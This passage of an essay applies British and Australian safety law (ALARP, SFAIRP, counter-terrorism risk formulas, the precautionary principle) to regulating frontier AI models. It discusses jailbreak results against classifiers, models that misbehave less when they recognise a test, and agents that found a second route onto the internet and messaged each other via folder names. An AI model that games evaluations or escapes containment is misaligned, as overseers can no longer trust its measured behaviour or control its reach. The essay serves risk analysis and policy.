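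Grading improves the schedule, though less than one might expect. Suppose only every third version is a major one needing three months of assessment, the two minor versions after it need two weeks each, and the developer still starts every assessment on release. The major version has no finding for its whole two months. The first minor version has none for its first month, because its short assessment relies on the unfinished major one. The second has none for its first two weeks. Users are therefore without a finding for three and a half months in every six, or 58 per cent of the time. If the developer finished assessing the major version before releasing it, the figure would fall to one month in six, or 17 per cent.

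### Safety cases with triggers

Some researchers want developers to keep a safety case up to date for as long as the model is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that each case should state which changes it covers and which require a new one. The developer could update the case at regular intervals or after a trigger, such as a new way around the safeguards. It should also check the case's assumptions against experience. If the case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, for instance, the developer should track the actual share after release.

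The paper's worked example sets its triggers in advance by building in margins. The imaginary developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better harnesses and prompting, and for extra training that uses up to about 10 per cent of the original run's computing power. Once either margin is used up, the developer must write a new case.

Margins of this sort would spare a developer from reassessing every small update, but they are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. Suppose a developer had tested Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness and allowed for the 25-point gain that OpenAI had measured on Sol, though on a different set of games. It would have expected a score of at most about 88 per cent, but Astra scored 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The limit on computing power has a different weakness, because someone can fine-tune away a model's refusals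 with far less than 10 per cent of the computing power used in its original training.

Other researchers would tie the triggers to live measurements. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal for "dynamic" safety cases, in which software links each claim to indicators that staff can monitor. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack, and link that claim to the model's score on a hacking test. If a new version or harness pushed the score above a set level, the software would flag the claim, and staff would have to revise the argument or restrict the model. Software could do much of the routine checking, which would shorten the three months in the schedule.

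The software can flag only what its indicators measure, and someone must choose the level that counts as a warning. Lee and colleagues note that regulators and developers already rely on thresholds for computing power, capability and safety scores, and that these thresholds are often incomplete or overlapping. A developer could set the warning level so high that the flag never appears, so an outsider would need to review that level.

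The dynamic method has been demonstrated on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. Lee and colleagues illustrate their own templates with a system that a government uses to evaluate tenders, which is a much smaller problem than a frontier model with millions of users. No frontier developer appears to have published a safety case that it kept current through several releases. It is therefore still unknown how often the triggers would go off and whether staff could revise the case before the next version shipped.

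## The objection that attackers adapt to safeguards

The ALARP calculations in the earlier examples treated harm like valve failure in a chemical plant, as an event with a certain probability that a safeguard reduces. Replacing one worn valve does not make the others more likely to fail. But two of the harms people most fear from frontier AI, help with weapons and attacks on infrastructure, usually need somebody who wants to cause them. That person will look for a way round whatever the developer installs, just as a burglar may try the back window when a shopkeeper fits a stronger lock to the front door.

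Safety engineering offers limited help against attackers who adapt because, as Feakins and colleagues note, safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. The most detailed argument about the problem comes from counter-terrorism.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had to decide which ports, power lines and buildings to protect first. Several of their methods rated each target with a formula:

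risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. A port with a 1 per cent yearly chance of attack, a 50 per cent chance that the attack succeeds and a loss of £200 million if it does would have a risk of £1 million a year. *R*₀ in the ALARP formula is the same kind of figure.

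Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a depot's gate is unguarded one night in ten, and an attack succeeds half the time on those nights and never on the others. The average vulnerability is 5 per cent, but an attacker who watches the gate will wait for an unguarded night and have a 50 per cent chance of success. Cox also argued that risks calculated this way for separate targets cannot be added to give a total, and that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget. He preferred a model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

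Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, added that a defender's estimates can change what the attacker does. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because he expects strong defences against them, and the bottom two because they seldom work, so he picks the third. Because he saw the ranking, the two attacks the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening.

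Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may do research of his own. In another of their examples, he can attack one of two ports. An attack on port A has a 30 per cent chance of success and an attack on port B has 60 per cent. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port. The defender can guard one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or divide the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. Port B looks like the obvious place to guard. The average number of deaths, worked out from Brown and Cox's figures, depends on what the attacker can learn before he chooses:

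| What the attacker can learn | Deaths if the defender guards B only | Deaths if the defender divides the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether an attack on either port would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker picks A if both attacks would succeed. A defender who does not know which row applies can limit the worst case by dividing the budget. Brown and Cox recommend this cautious approach, although it leads to 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker knows nothing. A company using ALARP faces the same unsettled choice between limiting the worst case and minimising the expected risk.

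Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders about which type of attack is the greater danger. In a set of figures that Brown and Cox invented, attacks of type A had succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, yet type B was easier for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, and unskilled attackers 5 and 10 per cent. Type A had the higher overall rate because skilled attackers had made nearly all their attempts with A and unskilled attackers most of theirs with B. If new defences against A led both groups to switch to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. The 91 per cent comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst would want more data, but an AI developer that ranks dangers by counting past misuse could misjudge them in the same way.

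### What risk analysts reply

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from the probability of an engineering failure, and that both depend on what the analyst knows at the time. Ezell then replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that nobody had shown that methods illustrated with toy examples would work at full scale.

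Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot account for facts that only the terrorists have, and that one small counterexample can refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. In the first row of the port table, the simple calculation gives the better answer.

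A committee of the US National Research Council took a middle position in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It called risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts, which endorses the three components without requiring anyone to multiply them. It also cited Cox's 2008 paper on the pitfalls of such tools, and considered those pitfalls sometimes minor and sometimes serious enough to invalidate the results.

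### Two routes and two safeguards

ALARP can account for an attacker's response if the company includes the attacker's reaction to the safeguard when it calculates *R*₁. This changes which precautions pass the test.

Suppose an attacker will make one attempt, which would cause £1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Route A succeeds 10 per cent of the time and route B 8 per cent. A £50 million safeguard on either route cuts that route's success rate to 1 per cent, and the disproportion factor is 2.

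If the attacker always uses A, a safeguard there cuts the expected loss from £100 million to £10 million. It saves £90 million, so the limit on required spending is £180 million and the company must install it. If the attacker can see the safeguard and switch, the results are different:

| Safeguards | Cost | Attacker's best route | Expected loss | Saving | Limit on required spending | Must the company pay? |
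|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | A | £100m | – | – | – |
| A only | £50m | B | £80m | £20m | £40m | No |
| B only | £50m | A | £100m | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| A and B | £100m | Either | £10m | £90m | £180m | Yes |

A company that tests the safeguards one at a time will reject both and leave the whole £100 million risk in place, even though ALARP requires both when they are tested together. The mistake is easy to miss because each rejection is correct for that safeguard alone.

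Defenders can point out that *Edwards* does not require companies to consider precautions one at a time, and that ONR expects nuclear operators to consider combinations. That answer works well for two safeguards, but ten allow 1,023 combinations. No company will estimate the cost of them all, so engineers have to judge which safeguards to assess together. They can do that only by considering what an attacker would try next.

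Missing a route also costs more when the attacker can look for it. Suppose nobody has noticed route C, which succeeds 6 per cent of the time. After the company has guarded A and B, the attacker uses C, and the expected loss is £60 million instead of £10 million. The company has spent £100 million to cut the expected loss by £40 million. Guarding all three routes would still pass the test, because it would cost £150 million and the limit is £180 million. If there were a fourth route of the same kind, guarding them all would cost £200 million, and the company could lawfully refuse to do so.

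A measure that limits the damage does not have this weakness. If the company could halve the loss from any successful attack, it would save £50 million however many routes attackers had, and it would have to pay up to £100 million for the measure. Brown and Cox similarly want officials to put less effort into guessing where an attack will come and more into building infrastructure that can withstand one or recover quickly.

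Route B might also belong to a different company. Someone who cannot get dangerous help from one developer's model may try a rival's, or a model whose weights anybody can download. Because *R*₁ counts harm that a precaution moves elsewhere, a developer could argue that its own safeguard saves only £20 million and does not justify its £50 million cost. Its rival could say that guarding B alone saves nothing. Neither would then install its safeguard, although the two together easily pass the test. Section 3 of the 1974 Act concerns the risks from each employer's own business, so a court might refuse to let one developer rely on another's weak safeguards. A regulator could avoid this problem by making the safeguard good practice for both.

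The example also assumes that an attack is certain. If the chance were 50 per cent, guarding both routes would save £45 million on average, the limit would be £90 million, and the company could decline to spend £100 million. The company would therefore need to estimate how likely an attack is, as well as which route an attacker would choose.

### A British law against deliberate attack

Parliament has already applied "so far as is reasonably practicable" to protection against people who mean to do harm. The *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* became law in April 2025, after the public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the law did not previously require the range of venues now covered to consider the risk of a terrorist attack.

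The Act covers buildings such as theatres, shops and places of worship where 200 or more people may sometimes be present. Whoever controls one must have procedures for evacuating people, moving them somewhere safer inside, stopping them from entering or leaving, and telling them what is happening. Where 800 or more may be present, including at large ticketed events, the Act also requires measures such as monitoring, control of entry and physical security. Those responsible for these larger sites must send the regulator, the Security Industry Authority, a document listing the measures and assessing how far they can be expected to reduce the risk.

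The Act sets no level of risk that a venue must reach. The Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025: Statutory guidance* (2026) explains that the Act assumes an attack might occur anywhere, so the duties do not depend on how likely one is at a particular site. The person responsible instead considers which measures would reduce the harm if an attack happened and, at larger sites, which would make the place less vulnerable. The Act therefore keeps the vulnerability and consequence terms of the American formula and drops threat. This avoids relying on experts to predict attacks, which Brown and Cox think they do badly.

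It also makes the comparison with cost harder. Suppose barriers outside a theatre would cost £50,000 a year and save ten lives in an attack, which at £2 million a life is worth £20 million. If the owner assumes the attack will happen, the barriers are worth buying. If the yearly chance of an attack there is 1 in 100,000, the barriers prevent an average of £200 of harm a year, and no plausible disproportion factor would make them compulsory. The Home Office defines reasonably practicable as "proportionate", balancing what can be done against cost, time and difficulty. That definition does not settle which calculation the owner should use.

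Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, describe how much governments can spend when officials concentrate on the consequences of attacks. They estimate that the United States spent over $1 trillion extra on domestic security in the decade after 2001. When a railway company complained that a new security rule ignored the low probability of an attack on a rail car, the responsible agency replied that it had not tried to quantify the reduction in risk because "risk is dynamic". Mueller and Stewart wanted the government to estimate the likelihood of attacks and apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The British Act limits the danger of overspending in another way. It requires only procedures from smaller venues, and these are mostly cheap.

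Enforcement also differs from the 1974 Act, which puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder. Here the Authority must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that those responsible for a site have broken the rules before it can fine them. For the larger sites, the maximum fine is £18 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A venue can use the fact that it followed the official guidance as evidence of compliance. The main duties will not take effect before April 2027, so it is not yet known how inspectors will judge what is proportionate.

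A similar law could require AI developers to assume that people will try to misuse their models, and to show what they have done about it. That assumption would be accurate for everyday misuse, since users try to get round models' safeguards all the time. But developers would face the same problem as the theatre owner when it came to an attempt to kill thousands of people.

### How long safeguards against misuse last

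A safeguard that cuts an attacker's success rate to 1 per cent may not keep it there as attackers adapt. The best evidence on AI comes from testers who try to make models give forbidden help, and it shows that safeguards have improved a great deal but are still not secure. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a method that worked across many forbidden biological questions on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one.

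Anthropic had similar results when it tested classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. In a private trial, outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a general way past them. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, four people got through every stage, one of them with a general method. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop a casual user, but probably not a well-funded group.

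Published results can also overstate how strong a safeguard is. In October 2025 researchers from several AI companies and universities re-examined 12 defences, most of which had originally allowed almost no successful attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. A developer that put the original figures into the ALARP formula would have overestimated how much those defences reduced the risk from a determined attacker.

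Once somebody finds a way round a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it within hours, whereas valves usually fail one at a time. The value of a safeguard therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the gap. Suppose attackers need 30 days after each repair to find a new method, and the developer needs three days to close the gap. The safeguard is broken for three days in every 33, or 9 per cent of the time. If the repair takes 30 days, it is broken half the time. Monitoring and quick repair may be worth more than a stronger filter, and a developer that assessed the filter alone would miss this.

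Research by the AI Security Institute in early 2026 supports that view. Its staff built an automated attack that got past classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. The automated attack set off many warnings before it succeeded, and the researchers advised developers to look for patterns across many requests as well as checking each one.

The amount of computing these safeguards need also matters to the test, and it has fallen. Anthropic estimated that its 2025 classifiers added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, and that a version it described in January 2026 added about 1 per cent. A developer that might have called such a safeguard grossly disproportionate in 2025 would find that much harder to argue a year later.

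### When the model recognises a test

A model can also adapt to safeguards without any human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a second way onto the internet soon after engineers had closed the first. The tests a developer uses to estimate how often its model misbehaves pose a less obvious difficulty.

In their 2025 study of training against scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more often after the training. The researchers then varied how far the reasoning treated the situation as a test. The models misbehaved less when their reasoning treated it as one, and the researchers could not rule out that this effect explained part of the fall in scheming they had measured.

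Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate, and an ALARP assessment based on their results will underestimate the risk.

The error can distort the comparison in either direction. If training raises the share of tests the model recognises from none to nine in ten and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while behaviour in real use stays the same. The developer would be paying for a safeguard that does not work. If the model recognises half the tests both before and after training, the measured rate is half the true rate each time. The developer then underestimates how much harm the training prevents and may reject it as too expensive when the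 law would require it.

Both errors can occur without the model planning to deceive anyone, because a model that has learned to be more careful with inputs that look like tests would produce the same figures. Testers cannot correct the figures just by counting how often the model mentions a test, since it may recognise one without saying so in its output. The study used models from 2025 in artificial situations, and the size of the effect may be quite different in newer models.

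Records of real use do not have this flaw, but they are available only after release and contain few examples of rare behaviour. A developer that doubts its test results therefore has a reason to favour safeguards that limit what a model can do regardless of how it behaves, such as restricted access to other computers. The developer can test these safeguards by having people or other models attack them, so it does not have to rely on how the model behaves while someone is watching.

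## The case for judging precautions instead of risk levels

Most of the difficulties so far come from having to estimate how likely serious harm is. Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis, two engineers who run the Melbourne consultancy R2A, think a company should instead begin with the worst harm that could credibly happen, list the precautions against it and justify each one it leaves out. They call this SFAIRP, after the words of the Australian statute. They use ALARP to mean calculating a risk, comparing it with a target and stopping once the figure is low enough.

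HSE and most other regulators use both terms for a single test, so the names can be confusing. Robinson and Francis are really attacking a target-risk method and recommending a precaution method.

### Targets and precautions

Cranenburgh describes both methods in a summary for Engineers Australia, the national professional body, drawing mainly on a textbook by Robinson and Francis. Both begin by identifying hazards and end by making sure the precautions keep working. In between, a company using the target-risk method estimates each risk and adds precautions until the estimate falls below a level it has chosen. These levels are subjective and differ between organisations. A company using the precaution method adopts at least recognised good practice for every credible threat that could be critical. It then considers every further practicable precaution and takes the reasonable ones, even if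 the estimated risk is already small.

In *SFAIRP vs ALARP*, an episode of their podcast, Robinson and Francis explain why they distrust risk estimates. Robinson admits that he probably once treated risk as something engineers could measure scientifically. If it were, two experts assessing the same situation would reach the same figure, and he says they never do unless they follow an identical procedure. In a later episode, *Target Levels of Risk & Safety*, they say that an engineer with a target risk level asks whether a danger is bad enough to need action, while an engineer using their method starts from a good idea and asks why the company would not adopt it.

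The method works through precautions in a fixed order, the hierarchy of controls, which puts removing the hazard first and relying on procedures or protective clothing last. In its *Public comment response form* (2022), sent to a review of the rules for major hazard sites, R2A complains that the hierarchy has two steps in the Australian Act (eliminate, then minimise), three in the courts' version (eliminate, prevent, mitigate) and six in most states. R2A prefers the courts' version because the longer lists give engineering measures their own step, even though such measures can eliminate, prevent or mitigate.

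Robinson gives an example of eliminating a hazard. An electricity company had a substation site beside a railway, and in a fault the steel rails could have carried dangerous voltages a long way. This was unlikely, and a target-risk calculation might well have shown that the company could stay. The company sold the site and moved down the road, which turned out to be the cheapest solution.

R2A also applies the method to building near a chemical plant. Under the target-risk method, planners draw a line where the calculated risk is one in a million per year and allow no buildings inside it. R2A would draw the line where the worst credible accident could no longer hurt an unprotected person, and require stronger precautions closer to the plant. Someone could even live next door in an underground concrete bunker with its own oxygen supply, at enormous cost. According to R2A, Victoria's regulator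 for major hazard sites has moved from calculated risk to an approach based on consequences. R2A's method need not be more lenient to builders, because its line must lie at least as far out as the target-risk line.

### The legal basis

The leading Australian case is *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). Shirt, an inexperienced water-skier, was paralysed after falling in shallow water near a council sign that read "Deep Water". The sign referred to a dredged channel, but he thought it meant that the water around the sign was deep. The High Court upheld the verdict against the council. Justice Mason explained that a reasonable person facing a foreseeable risk weighs its magnitude and probability against "the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of taking alleviating action" and any conflicting responsibilities.

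Procter (2019), a rail safety consultant who has written with Robinson and Francis, adds the case of *Turner v South Australia* (1982) in *Compliance vs. Due Diligence*. In that case, Chief Justice Gibbs held that failing to guard against a foreseeable risk is generally negligent if the remedy involves little difficulty or expense, even when the risk is not great. Procter concludes that Australian courts do not accept a "tolerable" level of risk as a reason to stop taking precautions.

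Both were civil cases about negligence. The Work Health and Safety Act 2011, which every Australian state except Victoria has adopted in some form, imposes a similar duty under criminal law. A duty-holder must eliminate risks, or minimise those it cannot eliminate, so far as is reasonably practicable. To decide what is reasonably practicable, it must weigh the likelihood of the harm, its severity, what it knows or ought to know, and which precautions are available and suitable. Only then may it consider cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Robinson and Francis also rely on the Act's stated aim of giving people the highest level of protection that is reasonably practicable.

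These authorities support Robinson and Francis's main point, since neither Mason nor the Act lets a company stop reducing risk once it reaches a target. But Mason mentioned probability, and the Act puts likelihood first on its list. A company may list its precautions before it estimates likelihood, but it still has to make the estimate.

### Theft of model weights, by both methods

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. In an invented example, a developer sets a target of a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft and estimates the present chance at 4 per cent. It limits staff access and requires hardware login keys, which cuts the estimate to 2 per cent. It then starts monitoring its servers for intruders, which cuts the estimate to 0.8 per cent. Because this is below the target, the developer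 adds no more precautions.

Under the precaution method, the developer starts from the worst credible harm. For example, a hostile government or criminal gang might steal the weights, train away the model's refusals and use the model to attack hospitals and power companies. The developer then lists all practicable precautions, ranks them and asks whether it would be reasonable to leave each one out.

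| Precaution | Step in the hierarchy | Yearly cost | Target-risk method | Precaution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the model off the internet | Eliminate | £3 billion in lost sales | Not considered | Leave out |
| Delete spare copies of the weights | Eliminate | £0.2 million | Not considered | Take |
| Limit staff access and require hardware keys | Prevent | £3 million | Take | Take |
| Monitor the servers for intruders | Prevent | £5 million | Take | Take |
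| Cap the data that can leave the servers | Prevent | £1 million | Not considered | Take |
| Buy chips that keep the weights encrypted in use | Prevent | £60 million | Not considered | Disputed |
| Prepare to warn likely victims after a theft | Mitigate | £0.3 million | Not considered | Take |

The target-risk method leaves out three cheap precautions, which together cost £1.5 million a year. Robinson and Francis would say that no reasonable company with a model this dangerous would omit them, whatever its risk estimate. The developer could not replace them with staff training, because procedures rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

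The data cap shows how the method can value a precaution without estimating a probability. Procter suggests setting out the stages of an accident in order and asking what each precaution adds at the stage where it acts. If the weights take up one terabyte, an intruder could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. A cap of one megabyte a second would stretch that to more than 11 days, giving the monitoring staff time to notice. Customers mostly receive text, which needs far less capacity. Anthropic announced limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

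The ALARP test would not require a developer to take a model on sale off the internet, because doing so would end the business. It might require this for a research model that only the developer's own staff use. Judging precautions therefore makes the developer consider an option that a risk target would have let it ignore, although the developer could still dismiss it too quickly.

### Whether the two terms mean different things

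HSE told its inspectors that SFAIRP and ALARP "call for the same tests to be applied", and the theft example supports this. Suppose a theft would do £5 billion of harm, the data cap would halve the remaining 0.8 per cent chance, and the disproportion factor is 10. The cap would prevent £20 million of harm a year on average, so the limit on required spending would be £200 million. A developer following HSE's guidance would have to install the cap, as Robinson and Francis would want, and only a developer that stopped at the target would leave it out.

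ONRSR, the Australian rail regulator, also considers that the two terms generally call for the same tests, although a court will use whichever one appears in the relevant law. It cites British evidence from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor as a starting point for gross disproportion. That evidence suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, about 2 for members of the public at low risk and about 10 for those at higher risk. ONRSR agrees with Robinson and Francis that a rail operator may not ignore a risk merely because it is small.

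The legal disagreement is therefore slight. The Australian Act even states the gross disproportion test that the British Act leaves to case law. The clearest legal difference between the two countries is the burden of proof, which is unrelated to the choice of term. A British defendant must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, while in Australia the prosecution must prove that it could.

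Robinson and Francis have a stronger case about practice. Robinson recalls briefing the board of an electricity distributor on why it could not use EG-0, an industry guide based on target risk levels. When he left the room, the guide's author was teaching the company's engineers to use it. *Journey to ALARP*, a presentation from the UK's Ministry of Defence, repeats HSE's view that the terms mean essentially the same thing. Yet one of its charts seems to allow a "broadly acceptable" risk without comparing further measures. A later slide corrects this by requiring the comparison if anyone has identified another measure. In the presentation's worked example, the disproportion factor falls to 1 in the lowest risk class, which removes the bias towards safety there.

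The rail safety consultancy Acmena asks whether ALARP and SFAIRP differ and answers, "Technically, no, but from my observations, yes." That seems right, and Robinson and Francis have moved towards the same position. They now say that ALARP is "mutating" into SFAIRP, and have decided to criticise target levels of risk instead of ALARP.

The Risk Engineering Society, part of Engineers Australia, wrote the *Safety Case Guideline* to show how a safety case can demonstrate due diligence under the Act. A notice promoting it, *Don't become test case*, warned that engineers who kept to the hazard-based approach did so "at their peril". The warning is fair for engineers who stop once they meet a risk target, but not for those who apply HSE's full test. In Britain, Miller's *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019) reached a similar conclusion but kept the name ALARP. It argued that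 because predictive methods are limited, only a well-reasoned argument can be a legally sound demonstration.

Regulators can also use both approaches. WorkSafe WA (2024), the Western Australian safety regulator, lists a precautionary approach, best practice and engineering risk assessment as techniques for demonstrating SFAIRP. When estimates are uncertain, ONRSR recommends assuming that a precaution should be taken unless there is a compelling case against it. HSE also has a precautionary rule. So a frontier developer could adopt much of what Robinson and Francis want without rejecting ALARP.

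### How much estimating remains

Robinson (2006), in *Common Law Safety Cases*, concedes that engineers still need to consider risk when testing the value of a possible precaution, though not when deciding whether the hazard is significant. ONRSR similarly asks for at least two estimates of the risk, one without the precaution and one with it, but accepts estimates in words as well as numbers.

How precise a risk estimate must be depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose again that a theft would do £5 billion of harm, that the disproportion factor is 10, and that the data cap would halve the chance of theft. The cap costs £1 million a year, so the developer must adopt it unless the yearly chance of theft is below 1 in 25,000. Few security specialists would put it that low for a frontier model, so people who disagree widely about the risk can still agree on the cap.

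The chips cost £60 million a year, so the developer must buy them only if the remaining chance is above about 1 in 420. Its own estimate after installing the cap is 1 in 250, which makes the chips compulsory. A colleague who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would conclude that they are not required, and asking whether leaving them out is "reasonable" would not settle the disagreement. The precaution method therefore answers the objection from uncertainty for cheap safeguards, but the decision on expensive ones still depends on the disputed probability.

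Avoiding a probability figure can also hide a disagreement. Robinson and Francis limit their method to credible threats, and somebody has to decide which threats are credible. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, whose estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are far apart, would probably disagree about whether extinction counts. If it did count, though, they could discuss cheap precautions without first agreeing on its probability.

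The developer must also know how much a precaution helps. Engineers can calculate how long a data cap would delay a thief, but they can't calculate how much it helps to train a model not to deceive its testers, because a model that recognises the tests may only appear to have improved. For such a safeguard, the precaution method is easier to start than the target-risk method, but it soon requires the same missing evidence.

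Without a target, the method also has no obvious stopping point, so it could lead to costly precautions with tiny benefits, as happened in the nuclear industry. Robinson and Francis can reply that a reasonable person would refuse an expensive air filter that removes almost nothing. But engineers could tell that the filters on Hitachi's reactor were not worth their cost only because they could measure the radiation dose.

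### Whether a list of precautions is more complete

Judging precautions, like judging risk levels, begins with a list of hazards. Procter accepts that there are essentially infinite ways for people to come to harm and infinite actions that might prevent it, so he proposes a formal check for gaps. Engineers compare their hazards with each group of people at risk and each phase of the project, from design to decommissioning, and then with each location. They consult earlier hazard lists only afterwards, because starting from an old list can reproduce its mistakes. An AI developer that tracked its model's weights this way from training to retirement would probably notice copies in old backups and on rented servers.

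General precautions also work against hazards that nobody has named, so an incomplete list of precautions can do more good than an equally incomplete list of hazards. The data cap, for example, would slow a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee or a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. Procter therefore wants engineers to add up a precaution's benefits across all the hazards it affects.

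Outsiders can also find gaps in a list of precautions more easily than gaps in a list of hazards. An inspector can compare developers and ask why one lacks a data cap that its rival has installed, but that comparison won't reveal a hazard that no developer has thought of. ONRSR treats a precaution as available if it is on sale or if someone could reasonably make it, so a company can't limit its list to what it already owns. R2A complains, however, that it is very difficult to get one industry to consider the precautions that others use. To prevent the theft of model weights, AI developers could learn a great deal from banks and intelligence agencies, which have protected valuable secrets for decades.

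AI developers have no established good practice to consult for precautions against a deceptive model. Any list would be short because researchers have not yet invented most of the precautions that should be on it. A developer could then adopt every reasonable precaution and still have a very dangerous system. Robinson answers that a prohibitively dangerous activity must stop. Procter thinks an operation probably counts as prohibitively dangerous if it ignores recognised good practice for a critical hazard without justification or an alternative. That test helps little where no good practice exists. The developer would have to decide how much remaining danger is too much, which is a judgement about the level of risk. HSE makes that judgement through the unacceptable band in its framework, and ONRSR encourages rail operators to set their own upper limit.

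## The Health and Safety Executive's rule for scientific uncertainty

Engineers who start from precautions instead of risk levels still need an estimate of the risk when a precaution is expensive. HSE faced this problem with suspected carcinogens and genetically modified organisms long before frontier AI. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, its 2001 guide to how it makes decisions, HSE explains that when nobody can estimate a risk properly, it assumes a credible bad outcome and chooses precautions on that assumption. Defenders of ALARP can therefore argue that the test was meant to apply even when the probabilities are unknown.

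### Ignorance and uncertainty

HSE distinguishes ignorance, where people are unaware of something that affects the risk, from uncertainty, where they know what affects the risk but cannot say how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. OpenAI was ignorant, in this sense, that its agents might send each other messages as folder names. A developer is uncertain if it knows that its model can answer questions about viruses but not how often the answers would lead to an attack.

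HSE deals with ignorance mainly by consulting widely, across disciplines and communities, and by publishing its thinking early enough for others to challenge it. Its study of Pinner Fair, a street fair in north-west London that draws about 50,000 people, shows how this can work. In 1993 HSE staff watched the fair from setting up to dismantling and took account of the views of residents, the council and the police. They found, among other hazards, that operators were taking rides apart while crowds were still present. Simple changes to the layout and organisation removed some of the hazards, and HSE saw significant improvements the following year.

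The people of Pinner had watched the fair for years, but nobody has that kind of experience with a model that finished training last week. Consultation can collect only what somebody already knows or suspects. It would still help a developer that shares its plans only within a small team, because an outside virologist or security engineer may recognise a danger the team has missed.

HSE divides uncertainty into three kinds:

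| Kind of uncertainty | Where it comes from | HSE's remedy | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sparse statistics or random errors in experiments | Confidence limits, further research, and varying the figures to see whether the answer changes | A laboratory trial in which very few people succeed |
| Modelling | Doubt about whether a model describes the real process, such as the growth of a crack in a pressure vessel | Peer review, openness to rival explanations and, where nobody can test them, expert judgement | Whether a high score on a virology test means that a model gives useful help in a laboratory |
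| Limited predictability | Outcomes that depend on small differences at the start | None stated | What hundreds of agents will do over thousands of steps |

HSE thinks the hardest problems arise when nobody can test the rival explanations. Confidence then depends on how the regulator chose its experts and dealt with their biases. That is awkward for frontier AI, because many of the best-informed experts work for the developers and independent experts disagree widely.

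### When HSE invokes the precautionary principle

For the worst cases of uncertainty, HSE relies on the precautionary principle, which began in environmental policy. The best-known version, from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science adopted a broader version in 2005. It covers harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain, and morally unacceptable, for example because it is unfair to future generations or because those responsible ignored the rights of the people exposed.

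Critics have long complained that the precautionary principle is too vague. Sandin and his co-authors quote the lawyer Daniel Bodansky, who called it "too vague to serve as a regulatory standard". They also distinguish precaution from prevention. If the science is conclusive, a government that acts on it is preventing harm, and the precautionary principle does not apply.

HSE's version is narrower than most. It invokes the principle only when two conditions hold:

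- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote.
- The science is so uncertain that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue an ordinary risk assessment.

A "good reason" can be evidence or a plausible explanation of how the harm would occur. HSE accepts a similarity to something already known to be dangerous, or a sound theory that has been peer reviewed where necessary.

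British government departments work from nearly identical conditions. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the evidence behind new regulations, has issued guidance on how departments should justify using the principle. Among the possible reasons, it ranks direct evidence of the harm first, evidence from a similar activity second and theory third. The committee warns that weak evidence is not enough to satisfy the uncertainty condition. A department must show that it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk, or to do so in time to act. It should also make every effort to reduce the uncertainty first, and review its decision as knowledge improves.

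The OECD, which advises mostly wealthy countries on economic policy, was similarly cautious about applying the principle to hydrogen fuel. It argued that gaps in knowledge about some of the risks did not justify using the principle, and that governments should proceed step by step, through experiment. That argument suits hydrogen much better than a contagious disease, because an early hydrogen accident would probably be local and teach engineers something.

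### The scenario method

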